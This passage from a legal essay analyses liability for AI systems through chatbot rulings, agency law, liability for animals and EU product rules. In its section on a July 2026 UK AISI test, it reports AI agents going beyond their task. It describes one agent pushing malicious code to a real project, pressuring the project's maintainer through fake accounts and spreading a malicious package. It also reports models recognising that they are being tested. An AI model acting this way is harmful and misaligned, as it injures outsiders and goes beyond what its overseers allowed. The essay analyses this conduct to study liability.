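Almost two years later, a court in China dismissed a claim over a chatbot's false answer. According to Song and Wu's report for a Chinese court newspaper, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a Mr Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot in June 2025 about applying to a university, and it gave him wrong information about one campus. When he objected, it repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he gave it information from the university's website, it admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and ran the chatbot.

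The court first held that the promise did not bind the company. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot make a promise of its own or act as the company's messenger, agent or representative. The company had not used the model to make or pass on such a promise, and had never indicated that the model's output would bind it. The judges also thought that people could not yet reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.

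They then considered which liability rule applied to the false information. They classed the chatbot as a service, not a product, and therefore required fault. They gave four reasons:

1. The chatbot has no specific use and no workable standard for inspecting its quality.
2. Its answers are not usually highly dangerous in themselves.
3. The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what it generates.
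4. Strict liability could burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

Because Liang claimed only a financial loss, the court could not treat the harm as unlawful in itself and had to decide whether the company had breached a duty. It said a provider must strictly screen out content that the law forbids, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more accurate. When a question involves major interests, the provider must also give an additional warning at the right moment. The court found no fault. The company had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers.

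Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final. The court had not published the full text by February 2026, according to *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (CTILS, 2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. Accounts of the case therefore rest on what the court announced.

Liang also failed to prove that he had lost anything or that the wrong answer had affected his application. His claim would have failed even under strict liability, so the case was a weak test of whether victims need to prove fault. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, nevertheless expects the judgment to be a valuable reference for later courts.

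This ruling, unlike the Canadian one, depends heavily on the chatbot being a general-purpose system trained on data. If a conventional program had displayed a written guarantee of 100,000 yuan, somebody at the company would have put it there, and the court could have treated it as the company's own promise. The third reason is also open to dispute, because the judges treated the provider's lack of control as an argument against strict liability, whereas Barcellona in Italy and Weil in the United States use much the same fact to argue for it.

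A patient who took ten times the right dose might have a stronger claim than Liang. CTILS reports that the court would expect more of services in health care, psychological counselling and emotional companionship, and would require conspicuous warnings when a question concerns personal safety. The patient would also have an actual injury to prove.

Warnings protect a provider less well against people who never used the system. In June 2026 a Munich court issued a preliminary ruling on Google's AI summaries, which appear above its search results. The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams, according to *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet, court says* (Belanger, 2026). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the judges treated the summaries as Google's own content and held the company directly liable.

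### Two meanings of "agent"

The Hangzhou court used "agent" in its legal sense when it said that the chatbot was not the company's agent. In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can affect the principal's legal position, as when a broker sells a house. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) takes four elements from the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law. The principal must show that it wants the agent to act, the agent must act on the principal's behalf and subject to its control, and the agent must agree or do the work.

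The word "agent" in "AI agent" only describes what the software does and has no legal effect. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, software cannot be an agent in law because it cannot make agreements, own property or be liable, so the legal agent is whoever deploys it. For example, if a literary agency used AI agents to offer manuscripts to publishers, the agency would be the author's agent. If a traveller asks an airline's AI agent to book a seat, the software acts for the airline, and the traveller is the other party to the sale.

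Divided control also makes agency law harder to apply to AI agents. Under that law, an agent is expected to be loyal to one principal unless everyone concerned agrees otherwise, but an AI agent may receive conflicting instructions from its developer, deployer and user.

The US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that a contract is not invalid merely because such a program helped to make it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". If a US court applied the act to the 24,000-franc sponsorship in Davos, it would have to decide whether the acceptance was attributable to the man who had gone to sleep, not whether software can make a contract.

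### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. US discrimination law applies mainly to employers, but Title VII, the main federal statute on discrimination at work, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of one. The federal statutes on age and disability discrimination have similar wording.

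In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of a federal court in California, allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed on this basis but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Disparate impact claims concern practices that disadvantage a protected group even if nobody intended it. She reasoned that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, whose software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". She also found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating the work to a person from delegating it to an automated system.

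The agent in this case is Workday, a company that can own property and pay damages. The judge did not treat the software as an agent in law. The statute makes an employer's agent directly liable, so the claim is not one of vicarious liability.

Chang considers control the difficult element. Employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run, so Workday could argue that it is an independent contractor outside the statute. Chang answers that a principal needs only the right to control, even if it rarely uses it. Employers can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule a rejection. The argument is reasonable, but customers can do some of these things with almost any supplier. Workday differs from an ordinary supplier because its software influences who gets rejected. Chang therefore leaves out vendors that only supply a tool, such as a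 database that does not score applicants.

The Workday ruling depends on how the employer obtained the software and on what it does. If a program rejects everyone without a driving licence because the employer asked for that, it applies a rule by rote and its maker is probably not an agent. A learned system that ranks people by patterns nobody wrote down fits the judge's reasoning better. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot, however, might not be an agent. If a personnel manager pastes fifty CVs into the chatbot and asks for the best five, its developer has never agreed to screen applicants for that employer. The employer would remain liable for its own hiring, and a company that sold a recruitment service built on the same model would be in Workday's position.

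No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants over forty to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she did so because common evidence could show whether the system disadvantages older applicants, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. One widely used system is easier to investigate this way than thousands of separate managers. According to Chang, Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.

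The case has moved slowly. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) criticised "troubling delays" by the applicants' lawyers and cancelled the deadline for their class motion, to be reset later. Workday argued that the age statute gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. The judge rejected this argument and, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately. The parties were still gathering evidence.

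### Amazon and the shopping agent

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, contains an AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop for its user. The Assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon told Perplexity not to let its AI products use the Amazon store. Comet users kept shopping there through the Assistant, which did not identify itself as an AI agent, and Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

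Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that also lets companies sue for losses, and on a similar California law. In a comparable 2016 case, Facebook had won against a company that kept sending messages through users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge provisionally banned the Assistant from Amazon accounts, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). She reasoned that users had given Perplexity permission but Amazon had not.

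In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. Judge Milan Smith wrote that "whoever" means a person or an organisation, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the tool, because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and the pictures and instructions went through the user's own machine.

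The ruling is narrower than headlines about AI agents being tools suggest. The court dealt only with access under the two computer laws and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. It also relied on the rule that judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, a restriction like the one on the Reichsgericht in the electricity cases. The judges feared that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime. A civil court deciding who pays for a deleted database has no such reason to read the law narrowly.

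The result depends on how the agent is deployed. Comet runs on the user's computer, and the court left open whether Perplexity would be the one gaining access if it exercised more control over the Assistant. A company that ran the agent on its own servers and logged in to Amazon from there would have a weaker defence. Whether the software uses machine learning matters less, since a fixed shopping script would also be its user's tool. But the judges limited the opinion to the technology described in the court filings and expected the law to change as AI becomes more sophisticated.

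Calling the agent a tool also moves responsibility towards its user. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's customers, because Amazon can still try to enforce its terms of service against them. In the same comments, published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, he expects disputes over how much a provider may do before a court treats it as the actor. In the PocketOS case, the same reasoning would suggest that PocketOS, not Cursor or Anthropic, had accessed Railway's system.

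When OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, there was no customer to treat as the user. By the court's reasoning, OpenAI itself would have been using the tool. But the statute requires intentional access, and OpenAI did not know about the breach for nearly a week, so that element would probably not be met.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). It had ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win on access, so the lawsuit returned to the lower court.

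### California's ban on blaming the AI

Assembly Bill 316 of 2025, the California statute that Yao cites, bars the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which is the kind of argument Air Canada had tried. Baker McKenzie explains that a defendant may still dispute causation, show that it could not foresee the harm, or point to the fault of others.

The statute doesn't create a new claim. If the patient with jaw pain had gone to a Californian hospital, the hospital could not defend itself by saying that the triage program made the decision, but she would still have to prove that the hospital was careless or find another rule that makes it liable. A company whose AI agent drifted from its task would also find it harder to rely on Yao's idea of a computational frolic, at least if its whole defence was that the agent acted by itself.

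A developer cannot use its model's autonomy as a defence, but it may be able to revive part of that argument by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. With a learned system, both claims often describe the same event. Courts will have to decide how specifically the harm must have been foreseeable. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the agent at PocketOS would find that particular token, but it was much easier to predict that an agent with access to live systems might delete something.

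The ban also covers only those who developed, modified or used the AI. Railway did none of these in the PocketOS accident, so the statute would probably still allow it to make its chief executive's argument about a "rogue customer AI" in court.

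## Liability for animals

Animals are property, but they act without anyone directing each movement, and in that respect they are closer to AI agents than tools are. The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping agent a tool, but a tool does nothing until somebody uses it. Most legal systems have a special rule for harm done by animals, and some lawyers would extend it to AI. Judges have argued from animals before, as in *Rylands*, where Mr Justice Blackburn's rule covered "beasts, or water, or filth, or stenches" alike (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*).

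### Wild species and known tendencies

Common-law judges divided animals into dangerous species and all others. A person who keeps a tiger is strictly liable if it injures someone, even if it has been gentle for years. A person who keeps a dog, a horse or a cow is strictly liable only if he knew that this particular animal had a dangerous tendency. Lawyers call this requirement *scienter*, Latin for "knowingly". The animal need not have hurt anyone before, despite the saying that every dog gets one free bite. If a dog regularly lunges at the postman and the owner knows this, he is liable for the first bite. An owner who knew of no such tendency is liable only if he was negligent.

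In England the Animals Act 1971 replaced these rules with a statute that keeps the division. A species is dangerous if people do not commonly domesticate it in the British Isles and its adults are likely, unless restrained, to cause severe damage, or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. The keeper of such an animal is strictly liable. For any other animal, the victim must prove three things:

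1. The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe.
2. This likelihood came from characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper knew of those characteristics. What an employee in charge of the animal knew counts as the employer's knowledge.

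The House of Lords read the second condition widely in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). Something had terrified several horses at night, and they broke out of their field onto a main road, where one collided with a car. The owners had not been careless about the fence. Horses do not usually bolt, but almost any horse may do so when badly frightened. By three votes to two, the judges held that a characteristic that is normal only in such circumstances met the condition, so the owners had to compensate the driver.

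The American Third Restatement also makes the keeper of a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm. For other animals, section 23 imposes strict liability only if the keeper "knows or has reason to know" of a dangerous tendency that is abnormal for the animal's category, and the harm results from that tendency. A keeper has reason to know of the tendency if he has information from which a reasonable person would infer it, but he does not have to look for that information. Section 24 exempts from strict liability anyone who keeps the animal because the law obliges him to.

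### Three civil codes

Under Article 431 of the Polish Civil Code, anyone who keeps or uses an animal must pay for the harm it does, even if it had strayed or escaped, unless neither he nor anyone he answers for was at fault. The law thus presumes that he supervised the animal badly, and to escape liability he must prove otherwise. Under the more unusual second paragraph, the victim can claim full or partial compensation even from a keeper who was not at fault, where fairness requires it, especially given how wealthy each of them is. A pensioner bitten by a millionaire's well-guarded dog, for example, might recover something this way.

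Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes an animal's keeper strictly liable if it kills or injures someone or damages property. However, if a domestic animal serves its keeper's occupation, business or livelihood, the keeper can escape liability by proving that he supervised it with proper care, or that proper care would not have prevented the harm. A farmer can use this defence for his cows, but a family cannot use it for its pet dog, and a zoo cannot use it for a lion, which is not a domestic animal.

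Under Article 1243 of the French code, the owner or user of an animal is liable whether or not he knew it was dangerous. This rule is so close to the French rule on things in one's keeping that someone harmed by a program would gain little by comparing the program with an animal.

### Why the comparison attracts lawyers

Kaniewski and Kowacz call the comparison between AI and animals both apt and misplaced. An animal is alive, whereas an AI system is an immaterial product of programming and mathematics. But both can learn new skills and act by themselves, and a human supervisor cannot predict everything they will do. Neither can be at fault, although the supervisor can. The law treats both as objects that people can own or transfer. Kaniewski and Kowacz find the Polish rule on animals, Article 431, very attractive for AI, including AI without a body. The operator would be liable unless the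 system had got out of control despite careful use in line with its instructions. They agree with the Polish commentator J. M. Kondek that a court could apply Article 431 to AI only by analogy.

Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu presented *Robots as Animals*, a framework for liability when people and robots interact, at a robotics symposium in Japan in 2009. Kaniewski and Kowacz cite it as part of a lively discussion abroad that generally accepts the comparison with animals as possible.

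An animal rule has one clear advantage over an employer's vicarious liability: the court does not have to find that the animal committed a wrong. It does not consider whether a dog was careless or what the dog believed. If the same rule applied to AI, someone harmed by a triage program would not have to persuade a judge to hold software to a nurse's standard of care.

However, the German exception fits AI poorly. Nearly every commercial AI system serves somebody's business, so companies could escape liability by proving careful supervision, while a private person who ran a home assistant for pleasure would be strictly liable. The Polish author A. Chłopecki proposes the opposite, making businesses strictly liable and consumers liable only for poor supervision. Kaniewski and Kowacz think this would need a new statute.

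They also expect careful supervision to be easier to define for AI than for animals, because a developer can design or calculate a system's degree of autonomy in advance. An incident in July 2026 gives reason to doubt this.

### The test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models, including their ability to attack computer systems. From 25 to 28 July, it ran cybersecurity exercises in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. It had not told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

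In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs.

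The attack did no damage, so nobody can claim compensation for it. But if the maintainer had accepted the code and it had wrecked the machines of people who installed the software, those people would have needed to identify the model's keeper. The institute chose the task, the tools and the internet connection, so it resembles someone walking a dog. Anthropic made the model and presumably still owned it. The Animals Act treats both the owner of an animal and the person who possesses it as keepers, so an English court that accepted the analogy could hold both Anthropic and the institute liable.

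In Poland the institute would have to prove that it was not at fault, and experts disagree about whether it took enough care. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying "You just don't test without monitoring". It also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the testing organisation Apollo Research, who considered the experiment reasonable practice but thought that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. On either view, the institute would find it hard to prove that it was not at fault in its supervision.

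Instructions alone would probably have been a poor substitute for monitoring. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack for the institute in a simulation without internet access. When a long task fills a model's memory, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before the attack and inserted up to 16 statements into this summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With all 16, it continued the attack in every observed run, although when they asked it separately, it mostly answered that this would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

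### What each keeper knew

For animals that do not belong to a wild species, the common-law claim requires that the keeper knew of the tendency that caused the harm. Before the July test, UK AISI had published an analysis of its cyber evaluations, which reported that every model sometimes tried to cheat. One attempt could have succeeded if the institute's own systems had been less secure. The institute therefore knew that models break the rules of an exercise. That does not mean it knew that they attack outsiders, just as the owner of a dog that steals food does not necessarily know that it bites.

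Anthropic had more information about the model. It had reported milder reckless behaviour in earlier models, such as searching for users' login credentials. But it said that Mythos 5's behaviour in tests before release was roughly comparable to that of its earlier Opus 4.8. In a separate assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic admitted that its audits had not led it to expect such severe misbehaviour. It had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

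That assessment concerns four other incidents, which happened in Anthropic's own evaluations. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed this on 30 July, two days after the institute's test ended. The run was part of a series that Anthropic regularly performs before release, so the evidence was probably in its files while the institute was testing the model.

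Under the Animals Act, a transcript that nobody has read would hardly count as knowledge. An American claimant could argue that Anthropic had reason to know because it held the information. The company would answer that the rule does not require it to search its records for danger. After the August to October publications, neither Anthropic nor the institute could deny knowing how Mythos 5 behaves in such tests.

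### From one version to the next

Knowledge of a dangerous tendency applies to an individual animal, so an owner who knows that his dog bites does not know that its puppy will. The closest thing to a comparison of related models is the institute's second experiment, which put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, each beginning with a record of failed attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, why it stopped.

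| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
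| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because many of its runs hit a length limit. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because something blocked it, so its rate of zero is weak evidence that it lacked the tendency.

A prediction of Mythos 5's behaviour based on Opus 4.8 would have been badly wrong, even though the two had scored roughly the same in Anthropic's tests at release. Anthropic's own replication, a single exercise with no permitted solution, also showed an improvement after Mythos 5, but a smaller one. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The rates for OpenAI's models rose with each version. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs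 unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the same increase, which the institute found in simulated tests before the model's release.

The improvement across Anthropic's models may also be partly an illusion. Mythos 5 suggested that it might be in a test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the later Anthropic models did so far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether the newer models behave better or only recognise the test. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain much of the improvement, and it found that additional training on good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning Mythos 5 had used to justify its attacks. GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem. It stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

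A court could reasonably presume that a developer who knows of a tendency in one version also knows of it in the next, until the developer produces evidence that the tendency is gone. The developer would then bear the uncertainty, since it controls the training and can run the tests. But this presumption would depart from the animal rule, and simulated tests would rebut it only weakly if the model could distinguish them from real use.

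### No stable species

The versions also make it hard to decide which category a model belongs to. Courts can sort animals by species because a species hardly changes within a keeper's lifetime, and long experience shows what tigers and cows do. Language models have no comparable grouping. If the category is all advanced models, trying to attack outsiders during a security exercise is not clearly abnormal, since six of the eight models did it at least once. If the category is Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 stands out. An American claimant would have to argue for the narrower group. An English claimant could rely on *Mirvahedy* and argue that the behaviour is normal for such models only during a difficult security exercise in which earlier attempts have failed, just as bolting is normal for frightened horses.

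A claimant could try to avoid the knowledge rule by comparing advanced models with a wild species. The statutory words "unless restrained" fit a model that can attack computer systems and that its developer offers to the general public only with safeguards. With those safeguards on, the model may do harmless office work, but a tiger does not become a domestic species when it is caged. Still, a court might well consider such systems domesticated, because millions of people use them at home and at work.

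### The maker and the copies

Animal law contains little about an animal's breeder or trainer. It places liability on the keeper, who is best able to restrain the animal. Nobody gives a tiger its instincts, but UK AISI inferred in its earlier analysis that a developer's training methods largely shape whether a model cheats, having found that cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability. A deployer cannot retrain the model. Treating the developer as a second keeper, as the English definition allows for an owner, would partly solve this problem, but it would work less well for a model that anyone can download.

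The copies also complicate the requirement that an owner know about his own animal. When a dog bites someone in Leeds, the owner of another dog in Bristol learns nothing about his own, but when one copy of a model attacks a stranger, the incident is evidence about every other copy. Under the animal rule, a hospital that runs the same model and has not heard of the attack lacks the necessary knowledge, although the developer may have received a report the same day. Once newspapers report the attack, thousands of deployers acquire the knowledge together and could all become strictly liable. The Restatement would limit this effect, because it covers only harm that results from the known tendency. One copy's attack on a software project would not make another copy's deployer strictly liable for bad advice on a tax form.

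### When not knowing pays

Under the English rule, a keeper who never examines his animal benefits from knowing little about it. This is a small problem with animals, because people who live with a dog can hardly avoid noticing that it bites. A developer, however, learns about an AI system's rare behaviour mainly by testing and by reading records. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and published what it found, and the institute investigated its own accident. Under a strict knowledge rule, both would have helped future claimants by doing so, while a company that deleted its logs could plead ignorance. Ramakrishnan's objection that testing creates evidence against the tester is stronger here, because under the animal rule the evidence changes the kind of liability as well as the chance of losing.

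The usual reply is to impose a duty to test. A court would treat the developer as knowing whatever a reasonable test would have revealed, which would remove most of the advantage of not testing. No general duty of that kind applies to the institute's tests, which depend on voluntary agreements with developers, according to CTech. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. The institute did include that model in its October study.

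The duty would not have made Anthropic automatically liable for the July attack. The company tested Mythos 5 before release but missed the tendency because it had not thought of the right exercise. A claimant would have to show that a reasonable developer would have thought of it. The court would then be judging the developer's precautions, so the claim would be close to ordinary negligence. Strict liability would matter only for tendencies that somebody had found or should have found.

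Testing itself can also cause harm, as it nearly did in July. If the law obliged a public body to test dangerous models, the exemption in section 24 of the Restatement could free that body from strict liability, just as it can free a public zoo that must take in dangerous animals. The victim would then have to prove that the tester had been careless. Article 431 gives such a victim a little more protection, because its second paragraph requires neither fault nor knowledge. A Polish judge who accepted the analogy could still order a wealthy developer to compensate a private software maintainer on grounds of fairness, in an amount left to the judge's discretion.

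## Software as a product

Product liability makes a manufacturer strictly liable for harm caused by a defective product. European Union lawmakers have rewritten this rule to cover software explicitly, so a claimant no longer has to persuade a judge to apply the rules for railways or animals by analogy.

### Why the 1985 rule seemed to leave software out

The European Union's *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) defined a product as any movable, apart from unprocessed farm products and game, and explicitly included electricity. In 1999 the EU removed the exception for farm products and kept electricity in the definition. Including electricity by name avoided the German and Dutch dispute over whether electric current is a thing.

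Many lawyers inferred from the express mention of electricity that software was not a product. A movable is normally a physical object, and the drafters apparently mentioned electricity because it might not be one. The mention would have been pointless if the word "movable" already covered intangible goods. Since electricity was the only intangible good they named, software seemed to be excluded.

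The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because drafters also name things just to prevent disputes. Whether software counted as a product mattered less when it was inside a machine. If a program in a car made the brakes fail, the car was defective and its maker was liable. The gap affected downloaded programs and online services, through which most people now use AI.

### What counts as a product and a defect now

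The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of "product". The preamble, in the Council's version of the text (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), mentions AI systems and covers software whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. A European judge applying these rules therefore could not follow the Hangzhou court, which classed a chatbot as a service and required fault.

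A product is defective if it is less safe than people can legitimately expect or than the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. For example, if a company replaces the model behind a home medical device and the new version gives dangerous instructions, the company cannot avoid liability by showing that the old version was safe.

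Several companies can be liable for the same system. A company counts as the manufacturer if it develops the system, sells it under its own name or builds it for its own use. The maker of a defective component is also liable, and this could include the developer of a model inside somebody else's app. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

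The victim can claim the whole loss from any of the liable companies, and a third party's contribution to the accident does not reduce the claim. This avoids the difficulty in French law of deciding whether the training or the instruction caused a bad output. The victim's own fault can reduce or exclude the compensation. A business that merely uses another company's system under that company's name is generally not liable under the directive.

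### Proving a case against a learned system

If the woman with jaw pain sues the company that made the hospital's triage program, she still has to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them. But once she has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for women with heart attacks. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and protects trade secrets.

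If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the program was defective. It presumes the same if the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. Once the injured person has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the injury is of a kind that typically results from that defect.

If the company hands over everything and the files still do not explain the program's decision, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows that what she cannot prove is likely and that proving it is excessively difficult, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and does not require the claimant to explain how the system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

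The company can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered while the product was under its control. This test is objective, so a developer gains nothing by failing to look for defects, whereas under the English rule on animals a keeper might benefit from not looking. How the test applies to AI depends on how a court describes the defect. Language models are known to give wrong answers sometimes, but a particular failure on one combination of symptoms might have been impossible to find.

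### Losses and claimants outside the directive

Only natural persons can claim, so a company that loses money through defective software has to use another rule. The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. If a faulty AI program ruins a photographer's laptop, which she also uses at home, she can claim for the laptop and her family photographs but not for her clients' wedding pictures.

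A claimant can also recover financial losses that follow from covered damage. According to the directive's preamble, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. A job applicant unfairly rejected by screening software therefore has no claim under the directive, and neither does a traveller who misses a refund because of a chatbot's answer.

Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, which matters for companion chatbots. Rzeczpospolita's *Biegły oceni, czy korzystanie z AI doprowadziło do depresji* (2026) reports that Polish lawyers expect medical records and psychiatrists' opinions to decide such cases. An expert would have to distinguish an illness from temporary distress and consider the patient's earlier condition and treatment. One of the lawyers, Anna Banaszewska, thinks the practical issue will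 be whether the system's dangerous feature usually causes that kind of illness. This is easier to establish than proving with certainty that the chatbot caused it.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes a model and a company builds it into a product, a person harmed by the product can claim from the company but not the volunteer.

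### Two abandoned EU plans

Two other EU plans would have covered some of these losses and more of the companies that use AI. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. These operators would have been liable even if they had been careful or the system had acted autonomously. Operators of other systems would have been liable unless they proved that they were not at fault. The plan would have capped compensation for high-risk systems at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for serious non-material harm that caused a provable economic loss.

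The Commission chose a weaker approach in its AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022 together with the new product rules. The directive kept fault as the basis of liability and allowed claims by companies as well as individuals. If a claimant proved that the defendant had been careless, courts would, under certain conditions, have presumed that the carelessness led to the AI's output. The Commission dropped the proposal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The liability of businesses that only use AI therefore still depends mainly on national law, including the old rules on dangerous activities, things and employees.

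### How far the member states have got

Member states must put the product directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products released that day covered by neither directive, because the old one covers only products placed on the market before 9 December. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

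Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive. Twelve states had drafts, including Poland, Italy and Germany, whose bill was in parliament. Seven more, including France and Austria, had taken first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

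States may not offer more or less protection than the directive, except where it allows them to. For example, they may decide whether manufacturers have a defence when nobody could have discovered the defect. Germany keeps this defence, except for genetic engineering, while Finland will continue to exclude it. Finland and Sweden also propose an easier test than "excessive difficulties" for the last set of presumptions, although the directive does not expressly permit this.

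In Poland, the draft had only just gone out for consultation in mid-September, according to Bankier.pl's *Odszkodowanie za wadliwe oprogramowanie i AI. Resort sprawiedliwości zmienia przepisy* (2026). *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy* (2026), by the Civil Law Codification Commission (Komisja Kodyfikacyjna Prawa Cywilnego), lists software, electricity and animals as products. Its explanatory memorandum, *Uzasadnienie*, says animals are named because under a 1997 act they are not things.

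The Polish draft treats the rule on excessive difficulty as a lower standard of proof rather than a presumption. If the claimant has made a defect or causal link plausible, the judge may accept it as established after warning the defendant and giving it time to respond. The word "may" could be a problem because the directive requires courts to apply the presumption when its conditions are met.

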